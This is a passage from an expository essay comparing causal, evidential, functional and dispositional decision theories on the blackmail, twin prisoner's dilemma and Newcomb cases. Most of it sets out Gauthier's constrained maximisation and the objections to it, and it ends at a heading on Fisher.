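# Blackmail and the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma: Dispositional Decision Theories and Functional Decision Theory Compared

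## The blackmail and twin cases, and what causal and evidential decision theory advise

Decision theory, a field shared by philosophy and economics, studies which choice is rational for an agent, given what the agent believes and wants. It does not evaluate the wants themselves. The main theories recommend the same option in most everyday choices, but their recommendations can differ when someone else can foresee how the agent will choose, or when another agent thinks in exactly the same way.

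In the blackmail case, a blackmailer targets only victims who she predicts will pay. In the twin case, a person plays a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological copy of herself. (A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.) Standard decision theory advises paying the blackmailer, and its causal version advises defecting against the copy. People who predictably do the opposite end up better off. Many decision theorists accept this and say that irrational people do better in some situations. Dispositional theories and functional decision theory (FDT) reject some or all of the advice. In dispositional theories, such as that of the philosopher David Gauthier, an act's rationality depends on the disposition it comes from. In FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose in *Functional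 Decision Theory*, it depends on what would follow if the agent's decision procedure had a different output.

### The cases and their payoffs

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent and her twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Both know that they reason in the same way and from the same considerations. Neither can influence what the other does. Yudkowsky and Soares give the case these payoffs:

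| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent gets nothing, twin gets $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent gets $1,001,000, twin gets nothing | $1,000 each |

The dollar amounts here represent utility, meaning how much the agent values an outcome, so they already include any concern a player has for how the other fares.

The blackmail case comes from the same paper. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information and do each of them $1,000,000 of damage unless the victim pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop it herself. She wants the money but does not want to incriminate herself, so she first predicts, perfectly, whether the victim would pay on receiving a blackmail letter. She runs the program, which also sends the letter,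 only if she predicts payment.

The program addresses an old problem with threats. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968) points out that carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, so the victim has some reason to doubt it. One remedy Ellsberg lists is for the threatener to bind himself irrevocably, and a program that only the victim can stop does this. In a similar case, Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* stipulates that the victim is certain never to face such a situation again, so refusing has no value as a signal to future blackmailers. Schwarz also makes the blackmailer extremely reliable but not infallible, so a committed refuser may still receive a blackmail letter.

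Both cases are related to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A transparent box A holds $1,000. An opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in B if she predicted one-boxing, or left B empty if she predicted two-boxing. In the transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing, and the predictor fills B only if she predicts that the agent would take B alone on seeing both boxes full.

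### Two readings of expected utility

Under both standard theories, an agent should maximise expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, she multiplies the utility of each possible result by its probability if she performs the act, then adds up the products. The theories differ over what "its probability if she performs the act" means.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the ambiguity with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will too, but it does not cause the next toss to land heads. Similarly, an act can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to produce it.

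Evidential decision theory (EDT) counts signs. It tells the agent to choose the act whose performance would be the best news, given everything she already knows:

```
V(a) = Σ P(s | a, x) × u(a, s)
```

In this formula, *a* is the act, *x* is whatever the agent has observed so far, and *s* is a state of the world that affects the result, such as "the twin cooperates" or "box B is empty". P(s | a, x) is the agent's degree of belief in that state, given that she has observed *x* and does *a*. The utility of doing *a* in that state is u(a, s), and Σ means she adds up the products for all states.

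Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only effects. It tells the agent to choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause:

```
U(a) = Σ P(k | x) × u(a, k)
```

*k* is one way things might be in every respect the act cannot influence, including how results depend causally on what she does. The other symbols mean the same as in the EDT formula. The only difference between the two formulas is that the act no longer appears inside the probability. This is essentially David Lewis's version of the theory, with the agent's observations written in. Other versions use probabilities of "if I were to do this, that would happen" or causal graphs, and they all agree in these cases.

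Causal decision theorists commonly object to EDT with the smoking lesion case. Suppose that a lesion both makes people love smoking and gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then evidence of cancer, so on a simple application of EDT, one should abstain. But abstaining protects nobody, because it doesn't change whether a person has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject CDT, agree that the right choice is to smoke, but they think the example is badly confused, because if everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke and the correlation would vanish.

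### Defecting against a twin

Let *p* be the agent's degree of belief that her twin will cooperate. CDT holds *p* fixed while she compares her options:

```
U(cooperate) = p × 1,000,000
U(defect)    = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000
             = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000
```

Defecting earns her exactly $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000.

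EDT evaluates each act using probabilities conditional on that act. The agent's exact twin makes the same choice she does, so if she cooperates, both cooperate and V(cooperate) is 1,000,000, while if she defects, both defect and V(defect) is 1,000. An agent who follows EDT therefore cooperates and gets the million.

The causal agent can be certain that the twin will do whatever she does, and can correctly predict that both of them will leave with $1,000. But she denies that this correlation gives her a reason to cooperate, because her cooperating would not make the twin cooperate.

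Newcomb's problem with an opaque box works the same way. Under CDT, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing for any fixed probability that the opaque box is full. Under EDT, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

### The dominance argument

The causal agent can decide without any probabilities. One act dominates another if it does better in at least one possible state and worse in none. Defecting pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the twin cooperates, and $1,000 instead of nothing if he defects. Defecting therefore dominates cooperating, so she should defect.

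A dominance argument works only if the states are independent of the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing and failing as settled when studying changes the chance of each.

Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about what kind of independence the dominance argument requires. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) explains that causal decision theorists ask for causal independence, which holds between the twins, while evidential decision theorists ask for evidential independence, which fails because each twin's choice is excellent evidence about the other's. So the argument gives evidential decision theorists no reason to change their view. Yudkowsky and Soares think that holding the twin's choice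 fixed while varying one's own is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. On their view, every method of imagining alternatives has its own notion of dominance, and none of these notions can be used to decide between the methods.

They seem right that the argument restates CDT's way of comparing acts, but it is still persuasive. A version of Newcomb's problem by the philosopher James Joyce, which Greene quotes, shows why. A rich psychologist stops a woman on her way to the bank and offers her a thousand-dollar bill. He explains that on Friday he deposited a million dollars in her account if he predicted that she would refuse the bill, and otherwise deposited nothing. It is now Monday, so the balance is already fixed, and it is hard to see what she would accomplish by refusing.

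### Lewis's argument that the two problems are one

The twin case and Newcomb's problem split the theories in the same way. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that they are a single puzzle, and that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

He first redescribes the dilemma. A prisoner defects by taking a transparent box with a thousand dollars in it. If he leaves the box alone, his partner receives a million. The payoffs are those of the twin case, and each prisoner's situation comes down to three facts:

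1. He can take a thousand dollars or leave it.
2. He may also get a million, but nothing he does now affects whether he gets it.
3. He gets the million if and only if his partner leaves the other thousand.

Newcomb's problem has the same thousand and the same causally independent million, but the agent gets the million if and only if someone predicts that she will leave her thousand. Lewis removes this difference in stages. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process whose result could support one. The best such process is to simulate the agent by putting a replica of her in a replica of her predicament and seeing what it does. The most readily available replica of a person is another person in the same predicament, such as a fellow prisoner. The partner's leaving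 his thousand is therefore one way for a process that could predict the agent to indicate that she will leave hers.

A fellow prisoner is often a poor replica of the agent, but Lewis argues that even a poor replica is enough to make EDT and CDT disagree. Suppose the agent thinks her partner will match whichever act she chooses with probability *q*. Under EDT, cooperating is then worth q × 1,000,000 and defecting is worth (1 − q) × 1,001,000 + q × 1,000, so cooperating is better when *q* exceeds 0.5005. Lewis's general threshold is (1 + r)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If the probability of a match depends on which act she chooses, he uses the average of the two probabilities. With stakes this lopsided, the partner's choice needs to match hers only slightly more often than chance.

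Not everyone accepts that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, reports the objection that Lewis overlooked differences in what the agents know in the two problems. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defends Lewis against one critic, José Luis Bermúdez. The dispute matters less for exact twins than for ordinary prisoners, because exact twins know, by stipulation, how alike they are.

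If Lewis is right, anyone who one-boxes because the predictor is reliable must, to be consistent, cooperate with a reliable twin, unless they can find some further difference between the cases. Lewis himself would take both boxes and defect, however certain the players were of deciding alike. He also thought Newcomb's problem couldn't be dismissed as too fanciful to teach anything, because it is the same problem as the prisoners' dilemma, and prisoners' dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

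### Once the agent has seen the prediction's result

EDT succeeds against the twin, but it does not protect an agent from blackmail. When the letter arrives, the program is already running. Paying costs a causal agent $1,000 and refusing costs her $1,000,000, so she pays. Schwarz thinks this is plainly correct, since a victim who is holding the letter cannot choose not to have been blackmailed.

The evidential agent also pays. Her formula takes into account *x*, everything she has observed, which now includes the letter. Before the letter arrived, refusing would have been good news, because it would have indicated that no letter was coming. Now that she has the letter, refusing indicates only that she is about to lose a million.

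If the victim is certain that the blackmailer never errs, the letter makes her certain that she will pay, so refusing has probability zero. The usual definition of conditional probability does not cover acts with probability zero, and EDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares formulate it, leaves them out of the comparison, so paying is the only option. If there is even a minute chance of error, EDT compares both acts and prefers paying, at −1,000, to refusing, at −1,000,000.

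CDT and EDT also agree in the transparent Newcomb problem. Under both theories, an agent who sees a million dollars in box B calculates that she will get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking only box B. She therefore takes both. The predictor usually foresees this, so agents like her usually find box B empty. Greene concludes that evidential agents' winnings in the original Newcomb problem do not vindicate EDT, because their success does not carry over to a close variant.

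The table shows the advice and the average results. In the two Newcomb problems, the predictor is right 99% of the time. The twin is an exact copy, and the blackmailer predicts perfectly and is considering the victim as a target.

| Case | CDT | EDT | Average result of following CDT | Average result of predictably doing the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
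| Newcomb, opaque box | Two-box | One-box | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| Newcomb, both boxes full and visible | Two-box | Two-box | $11,000 | $990,010 |
| Blackmail, letter received | Pay | Pay | −$1,000 | $0 |

(The extra $10 in the transparent case belongs to an agent who one-boxes when B is full but takes the $1,000 when the predictor has wrongly left B empty.)

### The traditional conclusion

Schwarz calls it standard lore in decision theory that people can be better off being irrational, and illustrates this with the blackmail, twin and transparent Newcomb cases. On this view, the last column of the table is accurate but proves nothing against CDT. Lewis gave the best-known reply to one-boxers who taunt two-boxers for being poorer, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He argued that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because the predictor had set it aside for irrational people. He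 conceded, with regret, that one-boxers may consistently reject this conclusion.

Threateners can profit from irrationality too. Ellsberg's list of ways to make a threat believable includes appearing irrational, and even being so.

A causal decision theorist can still prepare in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that she may find it rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its prediction, since the disposition will cause a favourable prediction, and still hold that one-boxing itself is irrational when she comes to choose. Parfit (2001) likewise argues, against Gauthier, that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition and irrational to act on it.

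### Acts, dispositions and policies

This reply depends on distinguishing several things that might be called rational. An act is what the agent does on one occasion, such as wiring the money this afternoon. A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way if a certain situation arises. It is part of the agent's make-up, so it can exist long before the situation does, and other people can detect it and respond to it. A policy is a complete plan that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. It need not describe anyone's actual tendencies, so an agent can compare policies she has never been inclined to follow.

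In the blackmail case, whether paying ranks above refusing depends on whether we evaluate acts or policies. Once the letter has arrived, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so paying is the better act. But refusing is the better policy, because a policy of paying if a letter comes brings the letter and costs $1,000, while a policy of refusing prevents the letter and costs nothing. The ranking changes even though everyone's desires and beliefs about the blackmailer stay the same. In the twin case, the agent observes nothing before choosing, so a policy consists of a single act and the distinction makes no difference.

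Before the blackmailer makes her prediction, followers of either CDT or EDT would pay for the chance to bind themselves to refuse, as Yudkowsky and Soares observe. Binding fixes the later act, so that no decision remains to be made. With these payoffs, a victim who knew that the blackmailer had picked her out would pay up to $1,000. The dispute is about the victim who had no such chance and now has to decide.

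One can resist the traditional conclusion by changing what the agent imagines varying when she compares her options. Under functional decision theory (FDT), she imagines her decision procedure giving a different output, along with changes in whatever depends on that output, such as an accurate prediction of it or a twin's identical reasoning. FDT recommends cooperating with the twin and refusing the blackmailer, even after the letter has arrived.

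The older approach evaluates the disposition first and then judges the act by the disposition behind it. In a 1986 passage that Greene quotes, Gauthier counts a disposition as rational if and only if someone who has it can expect his choices to yield at least as much utility as they would under any alternative disposition. Gauthier then holds, and Parfit denies, that acting on such a disposition is rational even when the agent knows that the act will leave her worse off.

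## Gauthier: acting from the disposition that serves one best

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes imagines a "Foole" who grants that it can be rational to make an agreement, but asks why people should keep it when breaking it would serve them better. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) replies that people disposed to keep fair agreements can expect to do better than people who are not, and that this makes it rational to keep such agreements.

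Gauthier counts a disposition as rational if its holder can expect to do no worse with it than with any other, and he counts the acts that come from it as rational too. In a line that Parfit quotes, Gauthier "identifies practical rationality with utility-maximization at the level of dispositions to choose". The agent still maximises utility, but she does so by comparing dispositions, and her particular choices follow from the best one.

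### Straightforward and constrained maximisers

A straightforward maximiser always does whatever she expects to serve her best. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even where defecting would pay more, and defects against everyone else, including anyone she knows to be a straightforward maximiser. She need not be an altruist.

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, describes these dispositions as competing in a prisoner's dilemma that unfolds in stages. The players first choose a strategy for making choices and adopt it as their disposition. Then they meet, try to work out each other's dispositions, and may promise to cooperate. Finally they separate, and each cooperates or defects. Other people can therefore respond to an agent's disposition before she acts on it.

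Sobel (2020), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes how Gauthier rejects an argument for straightforward maximisation in favour of a rival argument, for agents who can see each other's dispositions perfectly. According to the rejected argument, whatever the chance that the other player will cooperate, a straightforward maximiser does better than a constrained one if he cooperates, and no worse if he doesn't. But that chance depends on her disposition, because constrained maximisers cooperate with someone they can see is constrained and defect against someone they can see is not. Someone who treats this chance as fixed makes the same mistake as the student who thinks studying is wasted effort.

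Parfit points out that it would be better still to seem trustworthy while secretly remaining a straightforward maximiser. Gauthier answered in 1986 that people are too "translucent" for this. Others can read their dispositions imperfectly, but well enough that the deception isn't worth the risk.

### How readable people must be

How well is well enough? Gauthier's calculation scales the payoffs so that exploiting a cooperator is worth 1 and cooperating with a defector is worth 0. Mutual cooperation is worth u'' and mutual defection u', with u'' the larger. Three probabilities matter:

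- *r* is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one misreads him and lets him exploit her.

In every other encounter both players defect. The expected utility of each disposition is then:

```
Constrained:      r[p·u'' + (1 − p)·u'] + (1 − r)[q·0 + (1 − q)·u']
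                = u' + r·p·(u'' − u') − (1 − r)·q·u'

Straightforward:  r[q·1 + (1 − q)·u'] + (1 − r)·u'
                = u' + r·q·(1 − u')
```

Both start from u', the value of mutual defection. The constrained maximiser gains when she finds a partner and loses when someone exploits her. The straightforward maximiser only adds what he gets by exploiting others. Subtracting u' from both sides and dividing by r·q·(u'' − u') gives the condition under which constraint pays:

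```
p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)·u' / [r·(u'' − u')]
```

Suppose u'' is 2/3, u' is 1/3 and half the population is constrained. The right-hand side is then 2 + 1 = 3, so *p* must be more than three times *q*. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.2, both dispositions are worth 0.4. If *p* rises to 0.8, constraint is worth about 0.43 and straightforward maximisation is still worth 0.4.

The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. It falls from 3 to about 1.002 with the dollar payoffs of the twin case, rescaled so that $1,001,000 counts as 1. When mutual cooperation is worth a thousand times as much as mutual defection, people need only a slight ability to read each other.

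*p* and *q* are also connected, because both depend on how well people judge character. Suppose a constrained maximiser correctly judges anyone she meets with probability *c*, independently of whether they judge her correctly. Two constrained maximisers then recognise each other with probability *c*², and a straightforward maximiser exploits her with probability 1 − *c*. With the payoffs of 2/3 and 1/3, constrained maximisation has a higher expected payoff than straightforward maximisation once *c* is above about 79%.

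The formula leaves out the case where one constrained maximiser correctly recognises another and cooperates, but the other misreads her and defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves the argument by including this accidental exploitation. In the example, this helps constrained maximisers a little, because such a pair averages 1/2 each instead of the formula's 1/3, and the accuracy they need drops to 75%.

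Franssen's more damaging objection is that the argument applies only to a single agent who enters a population of simple rule-followers. With the same payoffs, the ratio of *p* to *q* must exceed (1 + *r*)/*r*, which is 11 when a tenth of the population is constrained and 2 when everyone is. If *p* is three times *q*, constraint serves an agent better than straightforward maximisation when more than half of the others are constrained, and worse when fewer than half are. A newcomer can find out which is the case, but people who are all choosing their dispositions at once cannot, because *r* is the result of their choices. So the calculation supports constraint among people who are mostly constrained already, and the Foole could accept that but ask why he should expect to be among them.

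### The exact twin

Exact twins can easily recognise each other's dispositions, since either both are constrained maximisers or both are straightforward maximisers. Constrained maximisation is therefore associated with $1,000,000 and straightforward maximisation with $1,000, so Gauthier's criterion seems to favour cooperating by a wide margin.

This argument has two gaps, though. A constrained maximiser cooperates only if she expects the other player to cooperate. If both twins expect defection, both defect, and this is consistent with their disposition. She can infer from their likeness that their choices will match, but not what they will choose. She needs another reason to expect cooperation, such as that both of them prefer it to mutual defection and know that they do.

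The other gap concerns how her disposition is supposed to help her. In the staged dilemma, other people see it and respond, but the twin sees nothing. MacIntosh notes that Gauthier's argument does not support cooperating in a one-shot dilemma where the players cannot influence each other by adopting dispositions. If someone made the twin by copying the agent after she became a constrained maximiser, then her becoming one caused him to be one, and the argument works. But if the two just happen to be alike, a change in her disposition would leave his as it was. A straightforward maximiser could then get $1,001,000 by defecting against a constrained twin who expected her to cooperate, so the dominance argument applies to the choice of disposition as well as the choice of act.

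So the phrase "can expect to do no worse" is ambiguous in the same way as "its probability if she performs the act". It could mean what having the disposition indicates or what it causes. If it means what the disposition causes, we also need to know the time from which to count its effects. Fisher's later version of the theory specifies that time.

### Carrying out a threat that has failed

If a profitable disposition makes the acts that come from it rational, then carrying out a threat should be rational when the disposition to do so is profitable. Gauthier accepted this in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). Vorobej's *Gauthier on Deterrence* (2010) describes a case in which a nation tells a nuclear-armed rival that it will retaliate with nuclear weapons if the rival attacks. In MacIntosh's version, the leader who makes the threat wants as little harm as possible to anyone.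 She prefers no attack to an attack without retaliation, and she prefers either to an attack followed by retaliation. She can't bluff because the rival can read her character. The situation will never recur.

Give these outcomes the values 1, *v* and 0. Let *a* be the chance of an attack if she does not intend to retaliate, and *b* the chance if she does:

```
No intention to retaliate:   (1 − a)·1 + a·v
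Intention to retaliate:      (1 − b)·1 + b·0

The intention pays if        b < a·(1 − v)
```

When *a* is 20% and *v* is 0.6, the intention is worth forming if it reduces the chance of attack to below 8%. Suppose she forms it and the rival attacks anyway. Retaliating gives her 0 and holding back gives her 0.6. On Gauthier's 1984 view she should retaliate, because it was rational to form the intention and the act carries it out. Parfit quotes Gauthier's explanation that the expected utility of her policy depended on "her willingness to stick to her guns", and asks why she should remain faithful to that policy now.

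MacIntosh reports that some philosophers found this conclusion so monstrous that they took it to refute Gauthier's case for cooperation as well, since both rest on the same principle. Ten years later Gauthier gave up the conclusion but tried to keep the case for cooperation.

### The test in *Assure and Threaten*

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) begins with a story about two farmers, adapted from Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's the week after, and both would do better by harvesting together. But the first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, and he doesn't care about his neighbour. Once he has received help, returning it would only leave him worse off. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and will help only if the farmer sincerely assures her that he will help in return. If he thinks he will have sufficient reason not to return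 the help, he cannot sincerely give this assurance, so each of them harvests alone.

The farmer would do best to give a sincere assurance and then break it, as people sometimes do. But he cannot choose both together, because choosing to give a sincere assurance involves intending to keep it. The best course he can choose is to promise help and then give it. Gauthier therefore judges a way of deliberating by its whole effect on how the agent's life goes, including the acts it makes possible. A farmer whose way of deliberating would lead him to return the help can give a sincere assurance.

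This can't mean that every sincere promise is worth keeping. Suppose someone unconditionally promises to meet a friend tomorrow, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. Missing the meeting would hardly inconvenience the friend, and Gauthier thinks it clearly rational to break the promise. But a promise can bind even if it wasn't rational to make it. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something when he should have known that the seller would take $50. If he felt free to withhold payment because the offer was too generous, nobody who knew this would hand over the goods on his word. The offer was a mistake, but he still did better by making it than by making no offer.

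Gauthier's test therefore compares keeping a commitment with never having made one. He calls an act *intentionally compatible* with the agent's past acts if she could have performed each of those past acts intentionally while consciously intending this one. Breaking a promise is incompatible with having sincerely made it. Leaving a plane ticket unused is compatible with having bought it, because one can buy a ticket without intending to fly. When an agent has to choose, she proceeds as follows:

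1. She checks whether any of the acts now open to her are intentionally incompatible with something she has done. If none are, she does whatever she expects to make her life go best from now on.
2. If some are, she works out how well she can expect her life to go if she chooses only among the compatible acts.
3. She also works out how well she could have expected it to go if she had never made this commitment or any alternative to it.
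4. If keeping the commitment is at least as good as never having made one, she chooses the best of the compatible acts. If it is worse, the commitment has proved foolish, and she chooses the best of all the acts open to her.

A foolish commitment may still be worth keeping for ordinary reasons, for example if breaking it would cost the agent her reputation.

Parfit's hitchhiker illustrates the test. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and offers to take him to town if he will pay her $1,000 when they arrive. He has no money with him and she cannot make him pay later, but she can tell whether he means what he says. Suppose that dying would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. Once in town, he would lose $1,000 by paying and gain nothing, so a straightforward maximiser would keep the money. Knowing this, he could not sincerely promise to pay, and the driver would leave him behind. Keeping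 the promise leaves the hitchhiker $1,000 worse off, but making no promise would have left him $1,000,000 worse off. By Gauthier's test, the promise has therefore not proved foolish, and he should pay.

Gauthier draws the same conclusion about Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich donor will deposit a million dollars in the agent's account at midnight if he believes that she then intends to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make her ill for a day. The donor is very good at detecting intentions, and nothing she does after midnight affects the money. Kavka thinks it can't be rational to drink, but Gauthier thinks it is. He points out that it would be rational for her to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into her mouth at eight, if that were necessary to convince the donor. Deciding to drink is an easier way to get the same million.

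A person strapped to the couch has no decision left to make in the morning, so the couch does not settle the matter. Gauthier's better point is that, on Kavka's view, a rational agent who wants the million has to get around her own rationality.

### Why failed threats do not pass

Promises and threats both commit an agent to an act that would leave her worse off, but she has to keep a promise after it has worked and she has received the benefit, whereas she has to carry out a threat only if it fails. Gauthier illustrates this with another pair of farmers, who share the upkeep of a lane. One of them plans to stop contributing because he expects his neighbour to maintain the lane anyway. The neighbour threatens to let it fall into disrepair if he stops. She would rather maintain it alone than have no usable lane, so carrying out the threat would hurt her too.

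If the threat fails, carrying it out does not pass the test. It would leave her with a ruined lane, whereas if she had never made the threat she would be maintaining the lane alone, which she prefers. So the threat has proved foolish, and she should go on maintaining the lane. She can foresee this, so she cannot sincerely make the threat. Gauthier concludes that his earlier defence of deterrence was mistaken, and admits to some embarrassment.

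The new test also rules out some useful promises. In one of Gauthier's examples, the agent gets 5 if neither person helps the other. If she receives help and returns it, she has an 80% chance of 8 and a 20% chance of 0, for an expected 6.4, so promising to return help looks worthwhile. But if she is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves her worse off than if she had never made it, and she should break it. She can therefore sincerely promise only to help if things turn out well. The other person gets 9 without cooperating. He can expect 10 from an unconditional promise but only 0.8 × 10 = 8 from a conditional one, so he declines, and she gets 5.

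Gauthier recovers part of this loss by allowing commitments to policies. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. One act of retaliation may lose money, but the firm can compare carrying it out with never having had the policy, and the policy may have earned the firm many times what it cost. Gauthier excludes "apocalyptic" threats, which would harm the agent more if carried out than the whole policy could benefit her. A rational agent could not carry out such a threat, so she cannot sincerely make it, however unlikely it is to fail.

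### A refusal that did not deter

In blackmail, the committed person receives the threat instead of making it. Suppose the victim has made it known that she never pays blackmailers, but a blackmailer wrongly predicts that she will pay and starts the program.

On the view Gauthier held in the 1980s, she should refuse, because being disposed to refuse was the best way to avoid blackmail and the act comes from that disposition. He accepted a similar conclusion about an example of Parfit's, in which a woman and a man are stranded on an island and she tries to enslave him by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. He protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats, and she can see that he has. Then, in a momentary lapse, she threatens to blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut. Gauthier held that it was rational to ignore her, and he answered the objection dismissively: "We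 are unmoved".

Under the 1994 test, the blackmail victim should pay. Keeping her commitment would cost her $1,000,000, whereas without it she would probably have received the letter and paid the $1,000. The commitment has proved foolish, so she should do what is best from here.

That changes if her refusal was part of a policy that has already turned other blackmailers away. Suppose each of them would also have demanded $1,000, and she would have paid every time. Refusing now passes the test if, without the policy, she would have paid at least a thousand demands, including this one. Few victims would face that many. The same calculation applies to Parfit's islander. After Gauthier revised his view, Parfit added that the disposition to ignore threats had once saved the islander's life. With that addition, the disposition's benefits outweigh its costs over his life as a whole, so the revised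 view still tells him to ignore the threat, even if he dies for the coconut.

The table compares Gauthier's two positions. The entries for deterrence are based on the values given above and the assumption that the rival would also have attacked without a threat.

| Situation | Result of keeping the commitment | Result of never having made it | Gauthier's view in the 1980s | Gauthier's view in 1994 |
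|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker, now in town | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | Pay the driver | Pay the driver |
| Nuclear threat has failed | 0 | 0.6 | Retaliate | Do not retaliate |
| Blackmail letter received despite a single commitment to refuse | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000 | Refuse | Pay |

The change also affects the victim before any letter comes. If she knows that she would pay on receiving one, she can't sincerely commit to refusing, and a competent blackmailer will foresee this and target her. The revised theory spares her from losing $1,000,000 after a failed refusal, but it also removes the protection that refusing gave her. Gauthier suggests that a policy of resisting threats may be the rational response to people who make them, and that threats might be pointless in a world of fully rational people. He does not develop the suggestion, and by his own test the policy must gain more than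 it loses when someone ignores it.

The 1994 theory also depends on the agent having already committed herself. A victim who never thought about blackmail until the letter came has made no commitment against paying, so she pays. Twins who have made no promises and adopted no policies are in the same position. Each should do whatever will make her own life go best from now on, and Gauthier describes this in terms of the effects of her acts, so each defects.

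### MacIntosh's objection

Gauthier proposes that the right theory of rationality is the one that would make an agent's life go best if she followed it. MacIntosh argues that Gauthier's revised theory of 1994 fails this test. Suppose the rival is certain to attack a leader who makes no threat. With *v* at 0.6, that leader can expect 0.6. If a sincere threat would reduce the chance of attack to 5%, a leader able to make it could expect 0.95. Under the revised theory, her aversion to an unlikely disaster prevents her from making the threat, so she is certain to be attacked.

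According to MacIntosh, Gauthier replies that an advantageous intention may not be available to a rational agent, because nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational. MacIntosh answers that this assumes retaliation is irrational, which is the point in dispute. On the 1984 theory, retaliating is rational, so a leader who accepts that theory can intend to do it. He adds that keeping a promise also means giving up an advantage, and he thinks this differs only in degree from what a person gives up by carrying out a failed threat.

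Gauthier seems to be right on the last point. When a threat fails, he argues, the agent learns that making it has left her worse off, and she would have to ignore this to carry it out. The farmer who has received help learns no such thing, because his assurance got him what he wanted. This difference in kind is a reason to treat the cases differently. It does not answer the complaint that threats can have excellent prospects, as Gauthier concedes at the end of the paper. He admits there that his theory puts some benefits out of reach, and that no account of reasons can make an agent's life go best as judged from every point in time. Under the 1984 theory, whether an act is rational depends on what the agent could expect when she formed the intention, while under the 1994 theory it also depends on what she knows when she acts. If the only standard is what she could expect at the outset, MacIntosh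 is right that the older theory does better.

MacIntosh also argues that the 1994 theory is self-contradictory. The leader could arrange for someone to brainwash her into wanting to retaliate. This would benefit her, so the theory recommends it, yet it would give her an intention that the theory forbids. This charge is less convincing, because no contradiction follows if Parfit is right that a disposition can be rational to acquire and irrational to act on. But this reply is awkward for Gauthier, who objected to Kavka that a rational agent should not have to outwit her own rationality.

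A further objection, which MacIntosh calls the reversion problem, would undermine promises as well as threats. Once the neighbour has helped with the harvest, the farmer's willingness to return the help can bring him no further benefit. He would now do best to deliberate as a straightforward maximiser, so it seems that he should switch to doing so and keep his afternoon free. The neighbour can foresee this and won't help. MacIntosh thinks that both of Gauthier's theories therefore recommend the same acts as the standard theory.

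MacIntosh reports that Gauthier replied, in correspondence, that an agent who would later abandon her commitments does not deliberate in the most advantageous way, because others would know that her commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but he doubts that Gauthier has described a way of deliberating that avoids the problem. As long as the farmer wants the same things after the harvest as before, he has the same reason to reconsider. MacIntosh would instead have him come to prefer returning the help.

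## Fisher and Meacham: when and by what beliefs a disposition is judged

Gauthier's criterion compares what an agent can expect from different dispositions, which depends on when the comparison is made. Before the blackmailer makes her prediction, a disposition to refuse is better than a disposition to pay, but it is much worse once the letter has arrived.

Which disposition is best also depends on the beliefs used to estimate its results. Suppose that the victim believed at eighteen that blackmailers write to everyone, regardless of character. By those beliefs, a disposition to refuse could only cost her money. She has since learned that blackmailers choose their victims carefully, and by her present beliefs she would have done better with a disposition to refuse. To define the best disposition, we therefore have to specify the moment from which its results count and the beliefs we use to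 estimate them. Justin Fisher's theory specifies the moment, and Christopher Meacham's specifies the beliefs.

### Fisher's critical point

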